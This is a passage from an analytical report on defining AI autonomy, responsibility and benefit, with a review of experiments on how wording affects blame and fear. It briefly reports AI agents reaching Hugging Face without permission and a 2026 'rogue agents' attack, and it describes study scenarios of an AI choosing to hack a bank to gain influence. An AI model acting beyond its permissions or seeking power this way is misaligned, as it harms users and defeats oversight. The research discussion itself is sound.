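A reviewer first assesses capability, which sets the highest level the agent could have. The organisation then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, considers lower levels. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system. The risk depends largely on whether people can undo what the agent does. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which programmers can reverse, with one that controls a chemical process. The woman can send back a kettle but not a tablet she has swallowed, so the home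 assistant might have A4 for kettles and A3 for medicine.

The cap does not always make sense. Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but they limit C1 systems to A1, the level at which an agent never starts anything on its own. A thermostat has almost no capability, yet households leave it alone for years, which is safe largely because it can do so little.

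Separate scales for agents' capability level and allowed level still don't measure what agents do without permission. OpenAI's agents, for example, were able to reach Hugging Face and did so without permission, but neither level shows that they did. A safety team would want a third measure for such actions, which it can get only by observing the agents.

### Laws, companies and task lengths

Legal definitions use the word more loosely. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention. The Act largely follows the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but the OECD says only in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in their levels of autonomy. The Act requires a system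 to have some autonomy to count as AI, though only a small amount. The home assistant has enough whether or not it asks before it buys, since both definitions include systems that only make recommendations. A simple thermostat would probably have enough too, but the Act excludes it because it only follows rules that people wrote.

The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and treats it as one of five dimensions of being an agent. It quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. An assistant that follows a fixed script without asking for approval would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, while one that works out each step itself but waits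 for the user to approve it would meet Anthropic's and arguably not OpenAI's. Lassiter and Bent also cite research by Shome and colleagues in which users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

METR's "time horizon" often comes up in discussions of autonomy, but it measures the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, so the figure is not how long the model runs without help. Adding a "buy" button to a product built on the model would not change the figure either. A thermostat can run for a decade without intervention, but its time horizon is negligible. Time horizon and autonomy are connected in practice because people are more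 willing to leave a model alone with a long task if it usually succeeds, but this connection depends on how people choose to use a capable model.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of autonomy nobody can assign responsibility properly. Their preprint gives each AI agent four scores, each between 0 and 1:

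- Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that knowing its supervisor's beliefs would not remove. If the assistant's beliefs have an entropy of 5 bits and share 1 bit with the daughter's, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.
- Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the set of approved actions.
- Evaluative autonomy is the distance between the agent's utility function and the supervisor's, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.
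- Social autonomy is the number of messages that the agent sends on its own initiative, divided by all its messages plus one. With 12 of its own and 7 on instruction, the score is 12/20 = 0.6.

An action counts as "approved" here if the supervisor would have chosen it herself with a probability above one divided by twice the number of possible actions, which is 5% when there are ten. Suppose the daughter would use a certain cheap pharmacy only 3% of the time, but the assistant uses it for 90% of orders. With ten possible actions, the assistant's executive autonomy is 0.9, even if she looks at each order and clicks "approve".

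The theorem uses only the product of executive and epistemic autonomy, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An assistant whose goals were the exact opposite of the woman's would have the maximum evaluative autonomy, and the threshold would take no notice. The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, and it sets four conditions on how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome:

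- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share exceeds the probability that she could have given to the outcome when she acted.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the daughter's settings affect the assistant, its orders affect the pharmacy's stock software, and the stock software's notices affect the daughter. Both programs have a product of 0.72. Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that a loop like this produces some outcomes that only its members affect, so only they can have a share. They then argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Three shares of at most 0.28 add up to at most 0.84, which leaves 0.16 that the conditions do not let us give to anyone. In general, the conditions conflict when the lowest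 product in the loop exceeds

1 − 1/(number of members in the smallest loop)

which is ⅔ for three members and ½ for two. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. They say that no extra oversight or audit can remove the conflict while autonomy stays where it is, and that acceptable divisions exist below the threshold.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends mostly on the Foreseeability Bound, which compares two different things. A share of responsibility is a fraction of a whole, while foresight is the chance of an event. If a man drives home drunk, knowing that he has a one in a hundred chance of hitting a parked car, and hits one, the bound allows him a share of at most 0.01. Nobody else contributed, so the other 0.99 of the responsibility goes to no one. The conflict with Completeness therefore arises even for one person, with no AI and no loop, whenever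 a harm was unlikely beforehand. This also makes it hard to see how acceptable divisions could always exist below the threshold. Courts use foreseeability to decide whether a person should answer for a harm, and a small but known risk is often enough.

The step from autonomy to foresight is also weak, because someone who can't predict a machine's individual actions may still foresee trouble very well. In their sketch of the proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that a person who shares little information with a machine can assign only a low probability to what it brings about. But if the assistant gets 95 orders in 100 wrong, at random, the daughter can predict an error with a probability of 0.95 even though she has no information about which orders will go wrong.

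Completeness is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal rule that each of several wrongdoers may have to pay for the whole of a harm, but under that rule the shares can add up to more than 1, as Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do. If we require only that the shares add up to at least 0.8, the threshold for three members rises from about 0.67 to 0.73, and the example passes. It would also pass if the smallest loop had four members, since four shares of 0.28 add up to more than 1, so on this account a company could fix its accountability problem by making its supply chain longer.

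Tibebu and Shemtaga report that 3,000 simulated groups confirmed their predictions, but the simulations follow the same model, so they don't test whether its conditions are right. The four-part profile may be more useful than the theorem. A company could report each score separately, and a customer could see, for example, that an assistant mostly does what she would have done but communicates with many other programs.

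### Personal autonomy

None of these definitions was meant for people, and applying them to people can give results that conflict with accounts of personal autonomy. Suppose a woman buys cigarettes every Friday but wishes she did not want them. Bertschinger's measure gives her a high score because her own past determines what she does and her surroundings hardly matter. On a procedural account of personal autonomy, she is not very autonomous, because she acts on a desire she does not want to have. Now suppose her neighbour has decided to trust a friend about food and buys whatever the friend recommends. Under the measure, the neighbour counts as a copier, even though she is doing just what she has decided to do.

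A procedural account is the easiest to write down. It ranks the woman's options once by what she wants at the moment and again by what she would want on reflection, and she chooses autonomously if the second ranking supports the choice she made based on the first. London and Heidari's model already contains both rankings. The weakness of this test is that it ignores where her considered values come from. If the assistant recommends the same ready meals for a year, she may come to endorse them wholeheartedly, and a test based only on her present rankings would count her choice as autonomous. Some procedural accounts therefore add a condition about how she acquired her desires, which would require a model of what she would have wanted without the assistant.

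Substantive accounts also restrict the content of a person's values. They might deny that a woman is autonomous if her settled wish is to do whatever her daughter tells her. This restriction could be expressed as a list of excluded values, but the list would contain the whole theory, and a company is a poor choice to write it. Relational accounts require variables about other people. Suppose two women have the same desires, endorse them equally and both keep an AI assistant switched on, but one knows that her daughter would stop visiting if she switched it off. A formula that contains only each woman's own rankings gives the same result for both, so distinguishing them requires a variable for what each would lose by refusing.

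Respecting a person's autonomy is a separate matter because it concerns what others may do to her. Assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences it is unsure of, come close to capturing this respect but do not. In the example based on Benavoli and colleagues' work, the assistant stops asking the woman about orders once she errs more than a third of the time, because it treats her answers only as evidence about what is good for her. A doctor who believes in a patient's right to refuse treatment would still ask, because that right depends on whether the patient is capable of deciding, not on how often she decides correctly.

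One could repair the game by adding a bonus for asking. In that example, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the limit on her errors from a third to a half, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh her say. The alternative is a constraint, such as a rule that the assistant never buys a medicine she has refused, however much it expects the medicine to help her. London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism are more like a constraint, since a large benefit is not enough to satisfy them. A constraint needs exceptions, such as for advanced dementia, and somebody has to decide when they apply.

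### Four devices compared

The table rates a thermostat, a Roomba and two versions of the home assistant. The two versions are identical except that one waits for the woman's approval before every order. Under Johnson and Verdicchio's run-time definition, a device is more autonomous the more its behaviour develops while it runs, without human involvement and in response to its surroundings.

| Definition | Thermostat | Roomba | Assistant with approval | Assistant without approval |
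|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information (A or A*) | 0 to 0.5 bits (A) in the example above | Above 0 if it remembers where it has been | Same as without approval, if she always says yes | Depends on how far its own records fix its orders |
| Own goals (Luck and d'Inverno) | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Choice of policy (Sanchis) | No | Yes, for movement, if it picks patterns partly at random | Only if it picks shops partly at random | Only if it picks shops partly at random |
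| Run time (Johnson and Verdicchio) | A little | Yes | Less | More |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Level 5, if it counts as an agent | Level 5, if it counts as an agent | Level 1 | Level 5 |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | A1 at most | A3 at most | A3 | A4 |
| Executive autonomy (Tibebu and Shemtaga) | 0, if it heats as the owner would | 0, if it cleans as the owner would | Same as without approval | Depends on whether it buys what she would |
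| Personal autonomy | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat's ratings vary the most. It ranks at the top by the user's role, because nobody does anything while it runs, and at the bottom by permission, because it can do almost nothing. A scale that measures the absence of people will always rate simple, reliable devices highly, because people can ignore them. This is harmless if everybody knows that the scale measures supervision, but misleading when a company puts "Level 5" on a box and the customer takes it as a measure of intelligence.

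Requiring the woman's approval moves the assistant from one end of Feng and colleagues' scale to the other, but does not affect whether it has goals of its own. Nor does it change the assistant's executive autonomy, provided that both versions order the same things. The definitions that ignore approval describe where the orders come from, which approval does not change. Which kind of definition is more useful depends on the concern. After a wrong delivery, a court would want to know whether the woman had a chance to stop it. An engineer who wants to predict next month's orders will learn more from how the software chooses them, particularly if the woman clicks "yes" out of habit.

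The last row is the same for every device under any account of autonomy that requires a being with values to live by. The choice between the two assistants can still affect the woman's own autonomy, and the version that never asks does the most damage if choosing her food is one of the few decisions she still makes for herself.

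## Whether wording changes what people fear and whom they blame

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the word "autonomous" leads lay readers to imagine a machine with a will of its own, and therefore to fear it, but they tested neither step. A fair test would give two groups the same facts about a machine, call it "autonomous" for only one group, and ask both how worried they are. The closest experiments either change the facts along with the wording, or measure trust or blame instead of fear. Their results are still relevant to parts of the argument, and some are evidence against it.

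### Blame for a bank hack

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado asked people in Britain and the United States to judge an invented crime. In the scenario, an AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, were to blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown, and how likely without the AI.

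In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. They rated the AI at 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Brown. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of their reasons concerned intention or foresight, 20% concerned autonomy and 18% concerned breaking a norm.

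The second study used three versions of the story, and between 52 and 56 people read each one. In one version, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asks for money and the AI chooses how to get it. In the third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI, which has come to value influence, then decides to get money and steals it.

| What the AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
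|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62.2 | 82 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People clearly respond to how much a machine decides for itself. When the AI chose the means, its blame rose by 26 points and Brown's fell by 37. When it also chose the goal, the ratings hardly changed further. This is some evidence against the view that blame depends on imagining a machine with its own agenda, because only the version where the AI chose the goal describes one. But the groups were small, and the study could have missed a real difference of about 11 points in the AI's blame. People may also fear a power-seeking machine more without blaming it more, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask about fear.

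In the last version, Brown does almost nothing and gives no instruction, yet participants rated his blame at 49 out of 100. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that people overlook the humans around a machine, but these participants did not overlook Brown, perhaps partly because the questionnaire listed only him and the AI.

These studies changed both what the AI did and how it was described, so they cannot isolate the effect of the word "autonomous". In the version where the AI chooses the means, it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The last version also contains "autonomously", but the version where the AI follows orders does not, and that version calls Brown "malicious". A participant who blamed the AI more could have been responding to its conduct, to these words or to both.

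A later study in the same series allows a rough check of the word's effect. Eighty people read that Brown had ordered the hack and that part of the AI had then "autonomously" taken customers' credentials and transferred the money. They rated that part of the AI at 49.7 for blame, close to the 47.4 in the earlier version, which did not use the word and in which the AI also had not chosen the crime. The two stories differ in other ways, and "autonomously" described only how the AI carried out the order. Still, if the word itself strongly affected blame, we would expect a larger difference.

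### The same act by a person and by a machine

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, and 160 people read that the AI had instructed Brown and that Brown had hacked the bank. When the AI asked him only to "generate money quickly" and he chose the crime, participants rated his blame at 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI when it had made the same choice. Brown also received more blame than the AI for making the vague request, by a similar margin (49.7 to 25.9).

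In the other swapped version, the AI tells Brown to hack the bank and he obeys. Only this version uses the label "the rogue AI system". Even with that label, participants blamed the AI much less than they blamed Brown when he had given the same order (57.3 compared with 86.8).

If participants had thought the AI had free will like a person's, they should have blamed it about as much as a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a person and as ultimately under human control, though they did not measure this. If so, the participants did not make the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio attribute to the public, or made it only in part. But a score of 74 is high for something that cannot be guilty. "Blame" also has several senses, which the scale does not distinguish. Some participants may have blamed the AI as one blames the brakes for a crash, while others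 may have meant that it had done wrong.

Other studies have had mixed results on whether people blame machines less. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and a study set in agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. They also cite Minjoo Joo's finding that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Joo's result could supply a missing step in Johnson and Verdicchio's argument if loose wording makes people see more of a mind in AI.

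### Adding the developer

The stories so far leave out the company that made the AI. Carro and Lagnado added it in a further study of about 160 people. In one version, Brown orders the hack, and the developer released the system to beat competitors despite finding in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer did not do adequate security tests.

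Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, at 77.8 when it had ignored its test results and 82.2 when it had not tested properly. They made little distinction between knowing of a danger and failing to look for it. A formal definition of blame based on what the developer ought to have known would also give similar results for the two cases. When the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the developer more than the AI (68.5) and far more than Brown (36.4).

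This result supports Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to describe the people around a machine. Readers can blame the company for the missing tests only if they know about them. However, both stories make the developer clearly at fault. We would need a version with a careful developer to find out whether people blame companies for what they did or just because an article mentions them.

Carro and Lagnado report that the developer's presence lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. Where the AI chose the means, blame for Brown, the user, fell from 49.7 to 36.4. But only the story without the developer mentions Brown's political campaign. The first study also left out the campaign, and Brown's blame there was 45, only 9 points higher than in the story with the developer. Samples of this size could produce that difference by chance. The AI's blame in the developer story was 5 points lower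 than in the story with the campaign and 10 points lower than in the first study, so compared with the first study, it fell about as much as Brown's. Participants who learned about the company's failings blamed the company but still blamed the machine heavily.

The last study in the series comes closest to changing only the description. The AI again chooses to hack the bank, but the story now explains that it consists of a language model, which plans, and an "agentic tool", which acts. Otherwise the text is almost the same as in the first study. Brown's blame rating fell from 45 to 28.2, and his rating for causing the losses fell from 42.2 to 25. The language model received 69.9 for blame and the tool 79.3, so the explanation did little to reduce the blame on either part.

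Critics of loose language often ask journalists to explain how a system works. Here a more technical account of the same crime left the software with most of the blame and reduced the blame on the human. That may be fair, since Brown had not asked for a crime, but it suggests that technical detail does not by itself direct attention to people. One weakness of the comparison is that the two studies recruited participants separately, and those in the last study were on average almost nine years older. Another is that they rated three parties instead of two, which may have led them to spread the blame.

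### Experiments that change the noun

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied the term used for a system. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", with about 40 people per term. They were told nothing else about the system. Among other things, they rated how complex and familiar it was, whether humans could control it and whether it had intentions. They also judged whether it would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from recommending products to diagnosing mental illness.

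The choice of term changed how complex and how controllable people thought the system was. This is the best evidence here that a word can alter beliefs about control, as Johnson and Verdicchio's argument requires. But "robot" and "computer program" mean different things in ordinary speech, so someone who expects a robot to have arms and a program to have none has understood both words correctly. To show that a term misleads people, a study would have to apply different terms to the same machine and compare people's beliefs with the facts.

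Langer and colleagues came closer to this in their second experiment, in which 622 people read about a decision at work. In one story, a system uses data about past breakdowns to assign a factory worker to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluates a call-centre worker's performance from the content and tone of his calls. Within each story, only the name of the decision-maker changed, between six technical terms and "a manager". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how far they trusted it to be a good one. Langer and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that terminology affects evaluations such as trust, as well as beliefs about a system's properties.

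In every story in this experiment, the decision-maker acted "autonomously without human intervention", so the experiment could not test the effect of that wording. It does show that the noun used for the decision-maker can matter. A writer who deletes "autonomous" but keeps "robot" may leave much of the reader's impression unchanged.

The experiment probably overstates how much a term affects newspaper readers. Langer and colleagues excluded 24 people who could not remember which term they had read. That makes sense for testing whether a term affects people who notice it, but many newspaper readers would not remember the term either. The stories were also only a few sentences long, so participants had little except the term to go on. Readers of a long article about the home assistant would learn what it buys, who pays and who can stop it, so "robot" in the headline might matter less.

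In the first experiment, participants with more affinity for technology attributed fewer human qualities to the systems and thought them easier to control. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's view that people outside the field are the ones who misunderstand. However, affinity means an inclination to engage with technology, which is different from understanding it. People who find machines unsettling may also avoid them, so the unease could have come before the low affinity.

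### Experiments with humanlike descriptions

Critics object to more than nouns, so Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whole descriptions in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They cite Emily Tucker, who runs a centre on privacy and technology at Georgetown University's law school. In 2022 she said she intended to stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" because she expected the terms to make the public overestimate what the systems can do. Inie and colleagues also avoid "AI" and write "probabilistic automation" instead, but they wanted to know whether humanlike language has the effect its critics expect.

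They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two autonomous vehicles, and wrote two short pitches for each. One pitch used humanlike language of a particular kind:

- verbs of thinking, such as "know" and "decide"
- verbs of action that suggest some independence, such as "monitor" and "choose"
- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- verbs of communication, such as "tell"

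The other pitch described the same product without humanlike language. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with one product described in humanlike language and its rival in plain language. They chose the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give better results.

Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the humanlike description. The combination of product type and language type seemed to matter more. In the first round, participants tended to favour products described with verbs of thinking, choosing the humanlike description 57% of the time for recommendation systems and 56% for personal assistants. For vehicles described with verbs of independent action, the language closest to "autonomous", the figure was 52%, which is within the range of chance.

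Even a figure of 57% can reflect a sizeable effect within one pair. When reCommender had the humanlike pitch and its rival IntelliTrade had the plain one, 74% chose reCommender. When the pitches were swapped, 58% did. Most people chose reCommender either way, but the wording changed its share by 16 percentage points. Wording can therefore matter for a particular pair even though there was no overall effect, but a general rule such as "humanlike language increases trust" does not hold across these products.

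Where verbs of thinking made a difference, they made products more attractive, which is a problem for the claim about fear. LaCroix and colleagues, who argue that companies benefit from humanlike terms, would expect this, while Johnson and Verdicchio would expect such terms to make people uneasy. Both could be right about different machines. Someone may like a shopping assistant that "knows" her tastes but dislike a drone that "knows" where she is. This would also explain why results differ by product and average out to nothing.

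Inie and colleagues asked participants which product in each pair they trusted more, so the study could not have detected whether humanlike language in one pitch made readers nervous about the whole category. Participants who feared both products still had to choose one, and some explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils. To test fear, it would have been more suitable to show the two kinds of pitch to separate groups and ask them to rate each product.

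### Anxiety in headlines

According to Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from how headlines present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of human control. They applied it to major newspapers before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Coverage grew, its tone became more negative and the index rose, mainly because of regional newspapers.

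This is good evidence that journalists changed how they wrote, but it cannot show that readers became more anxious, because the index measures only headlines. The index also counts descriptions of AI as autonomous as signs of anxiety, which assumes the connection that Johnson and Verdicchio need to prove. We also cannot tell how much the wording changed independently of events. ChatGPT gave newspapers something new to report, and a headline about a system that operates without supervision may be accurate.

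Comparing coverage of a single event avoids that last difficulty. Brauner and colleagues describe a study of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the match in which the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often presented the program as unthreatening. Both groups of articles covered the same match, so the difference must come from the writers, their editors or the conditions they worked under. But this study also examined only the articles, not their effect on readers. Chinese and American readers differ in so many ways that a difference in their fears would be hard to attribute to those articles.

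*Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) reviews earlier studies of news coverage from several countries and finds that it was mostly positive or mixed. In Germany, more than twice as many articles mentioned opportunities as mentioned risks. Companies and economic topics dominated the coverage, and only 4% of the German articles cited anyone from civil society. This pattern is more consistent with the complaint that journalists repeat what companies tell them than with the complaint that they spread alarm.

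### What surveys add

Most surveys supply the words that people respond to. Kieslich and colleagues instead asked Germans an open question about which AI issues mattered most. They ran fifteen surveys between May 2020 and April 2021, with 14,988 respondents. Most respondents had not been concerned with AI. Those who had thought about it mostly mentioned particular uses, above all self-driving cars, and few raised ethical issues. Researchers and journalists had by then used "autonomous" for years without making AI a common worry in Germany, though a word may have no effect until people have a reason to notice it.

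People in Switzerland became less accepting of decisions made by AI after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, both weighted to represent the population. Respondents considered seven decisions, including medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners. On average across the seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for an AI to decide rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans involved rose from 18% to 26%. Few people in either year wanted an AI to decide alone (8% in 2022 and 7% in 2023).

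The questions were the same both times, so the survey's wording cannot explain the change, though the wording of what people read elsewhere might. Swiss newspapers wrote far more about AI in 2023, and Baumann and colleagues think the coverage probably did much to shape opinion. But those articles also reported real faults, such as false answers and bias. Nearly half the respondents in 2023 had used ChatGPT, and some had presumably seen it make mistakes. The survey cannot separate the effects of wording, reported faults and personal experience, and Baumann and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

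Before asking about these decisions, both surveys explained "artificial intelligence" as software in use today, such as Siri and self-driving cars. They told respondents to disregard "unrealistic" machines such as Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. This resembles the remedy Johnson and Verdicchio propose, but opposition still grew. The explanation may not have worked, since telling people to forget Skynet could also remind them of it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it may have discouraged people from admitting fears it had called unrealistic. They recommend giving different groups different definitions of AI, which would show how much the definition matters.

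In this survey, digital skills had no statistically significant relation to acceptance in either year, after controlling for education, age and other characteristics. This suggests that unease did not come mainly from not knowing how computers work. However, the measure of skills covered terms such as "phishing" and "cache", so it may miss the understanding of AI that matters here. University graduates were slightly more accepting in 2023, by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, than people with other advanced education.

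Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do in the next decade, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random. People's opinion of an outcome depended almost entirely on the risks and benefits they saw in it, and had no significant relation to how likely they thought it was. Johnson and Verdicchio treat public fear as the result of a false prediction about machines. The survey results suggest that convincing people that an outcome is unlikely would not make them like it any better, although it might make them less worried about it.

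Members of the public don't always overlook the people behind AI, either. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2019 British study in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots, as Johnson and Verdicchio might have predicted. But respondents also felt powerless over how AI would develop, because they thought governments and companies were in charge of it. Johnson and Verdicchio want the public to have this concern, and respondents had it even though some of them associated AI with robots.

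All of these surveys predate the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A new survey that found more fear would have the same problem as the Swiss one, because people heard about the attack and the term "rogue agents" at the same time, often in the same sentence.

### An experiment that would separate words from events

An experiment could separate the effect of the word "autonomous" from the effect of the assistant's behavior by varying them independently. Suppose a pharmacy runs out of the older woman's tablets and the home assistant finds them at another. In one story it waits for her daughter's approval before buying them, and in the other it buys them without asking. Each story has two versions, identical except that one says "autonomous assistant" and the other says "assistant". Each participant reads one of the four versions, chosen at random.

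Every version must state plainly whether anyone approved the order. Otherwise participants might take "autonomous" as a clue that nobody did. In the stories where nobody did, they would be right, and any extra worry would come from learning that fact. The fear that Johnson and Verdicchio call misplaced is the fear the word adds once people know what happened. At the end, the researchers would check that participants had understood whether anyone approved the order, but should report the results both with and without those who had not.

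Participants would first say how worried they would be if their own mother used the assistant. They would then answer an open question about who or what was responsible, before seeing any list of candidates, so that the list could not influence whether they mentioned the company. Next, they would rate how much they blamed the assistant, the company, the pharmacy and the daughter. Finally, they would say whether they think the assistant has interests of its own and whether its makers can control it, since the argument depends on those beliefs.

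Such an experiment needs more people than most of those described above. Ratings on a 0–100 scale in Carro and Lagnado's studies typically had a standard deviation of about 30. Researchers would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect of the word at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 3,100 to find out whether the word adds 6 points more worry when the assistant buys without asking than when it waits. A smaller effect could still exist, but it would be minor compared with the 26-point rise in the AI's blame when it chose the crime itself.

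Another group could read a sentence explaining that "autonomous" means only that the assistant can act without a person's help, and that it has no wishes of its own. If the explanation made people less likely to believe the machine has a will, and also less worried, that would strongly support Johnson and Verdicchio's account. If it changed the belief but not the worry, people would have to be worried about something else, such as being given the wrong tablets.

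Studies of product names need to measure behaviour as well as opinion. To check Rehak's claim about Tesla's "autopilot", researchers could put drivers in a simulator with identical software and instructions, call the feature "autopilot" for half of them and "assisted driving" for the rest, and record how long they look away from the road. A questionnaire alone could miss the effect that matters most, because drivers may say they know they must pay attention but still read their messages.

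A single story also cannot reproduce the effect of years of reading. A news site could randomly assign willing subscribers to see the same articles under headlines with or without words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" for six months, and survey them before and after. If another attack like the one on Hugging Face happened during that time, both groups would hear about it, so it could not by itself explain a difference between them. Both groups would also see other newspapers' headlines, which would make any effect of the site's wording harder to detect.

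## Whether a formal definition can keep what the ordinary word means

People who argue about whether a home assistant is "beneficial" could settle the matter with a formula, but only if applying it would still answer their original question. Several philosophers and social scientists doubt that any formula for such a word can do this.

### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people can reasonably dispute the proper use of some concepts endlessly. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team is playing best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win others over to both their team and their idea of good bowling.

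Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It gives credit for some valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
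6. All sides trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as a team that first showed how to play the game.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

The last two conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two things and could stop arguing once they noticed. Gallie's main political example is democracy. Some people mostly mean the majority's power to choose and remove governments, some mean equal access to office, and others mean constant participation in political life. All of them claim to inherit a long tradition of revolt against inequality. Gallie was unsure whether democracy meets the seventh condition, because competition over the word might only inflame conflicts between nations.

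Personal autonomy fits the conditions fairly well. Supporters of procedural, substantive and relational accounts all value self-government but rank its parts differently, and they know one another's arguments. Machine autonomy fails the first condition, at least as engineers use the term, since a vacuum cleaner is not better merely for being more autonomous. "Responsible" in the causal sense also fails it, because calling a storm responsible for a shipwreck does not credit the storm with an achievement. Many arguments about responsibility also end when the speakers say which of Hart's senses they mean, which suggests that the arguments came from confusion. "Responsibly" used as praise, as in "acts responsibly", fits the conditions better.

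"Beneficial" meets the first four conditions, but it is hard to name an exemplar. Doctors can appeal to a long medical tradition, whereas AI developers have no admired machine they are all trying to match. Some disputes about benefit also disappear once people say who is supposed to benefit. A company that says its assistant helps customers on average does not contradict a daughter who says it does not help her mother.

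Adopting a formula for a concept that really is contested is like introducing points into Gallie's championship, where there would be a winner only because the organisers had chosen one team's idea of how to play. For example, a test of personal autonomy that compares a woman's choice with her considered desires assumes that the procedural account is correct.

Gallie thought that argument over a contested concept can still give someone a good reason to change sides. A wavering supporter may switch because watching another team helps him see more clearly what he had always admired in the exemplar, even if the same game impresses his friends without winning them over. Gallie defends contested concepts only conditionally, since he accepts that the drawbacks of the competition may be too great. A pharmacy that needs a rule on refused medicines by Friday can't wait for philosophers to agree, but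 it can adopt a rule for that purpose without claiming to have defined autonomy.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers use Bernard Williams's term "thick" for concepts such as cruelty, generosity and rudeness, which combine description with evaluation. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that not every bad act is selfish, because selfishness also requires putting oneself ahead of others to some degree. "Responsible", used as praise, is thick because it describes someone as taking her duties seriously and commends her for it. "Autonomous" is arguably thick when people apply it to a person, and mainly descriptive when engineers apply it to a machine. "Beneficial" is closer to thin, because it means little more than "good for somebody".

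Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a plain description can be enough to establish a thick claim. In her view, anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by indicating a lack of respect must accept that it was rude. If she is right, a purely factual definition could capture a word of praise or blame. Critics reply with words such as "lewd", whose values many people reject. By Foot's reasoning, anyone who accepts that a sexual display is overt must accept that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. Yet someone can accept the description and see nothing bad in the display. The encyclopedia does not settle whether this reply defeats Foot.

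Suppose the maker of an AI assistant defines a responsible product as one that has passed three yearly safety audits. A customer can agree that the assistant passed and still deny that it deserves praise. The definition is exact, but "responsible" is useful in an advertisement because readers still associate it with its ordinary meaning.

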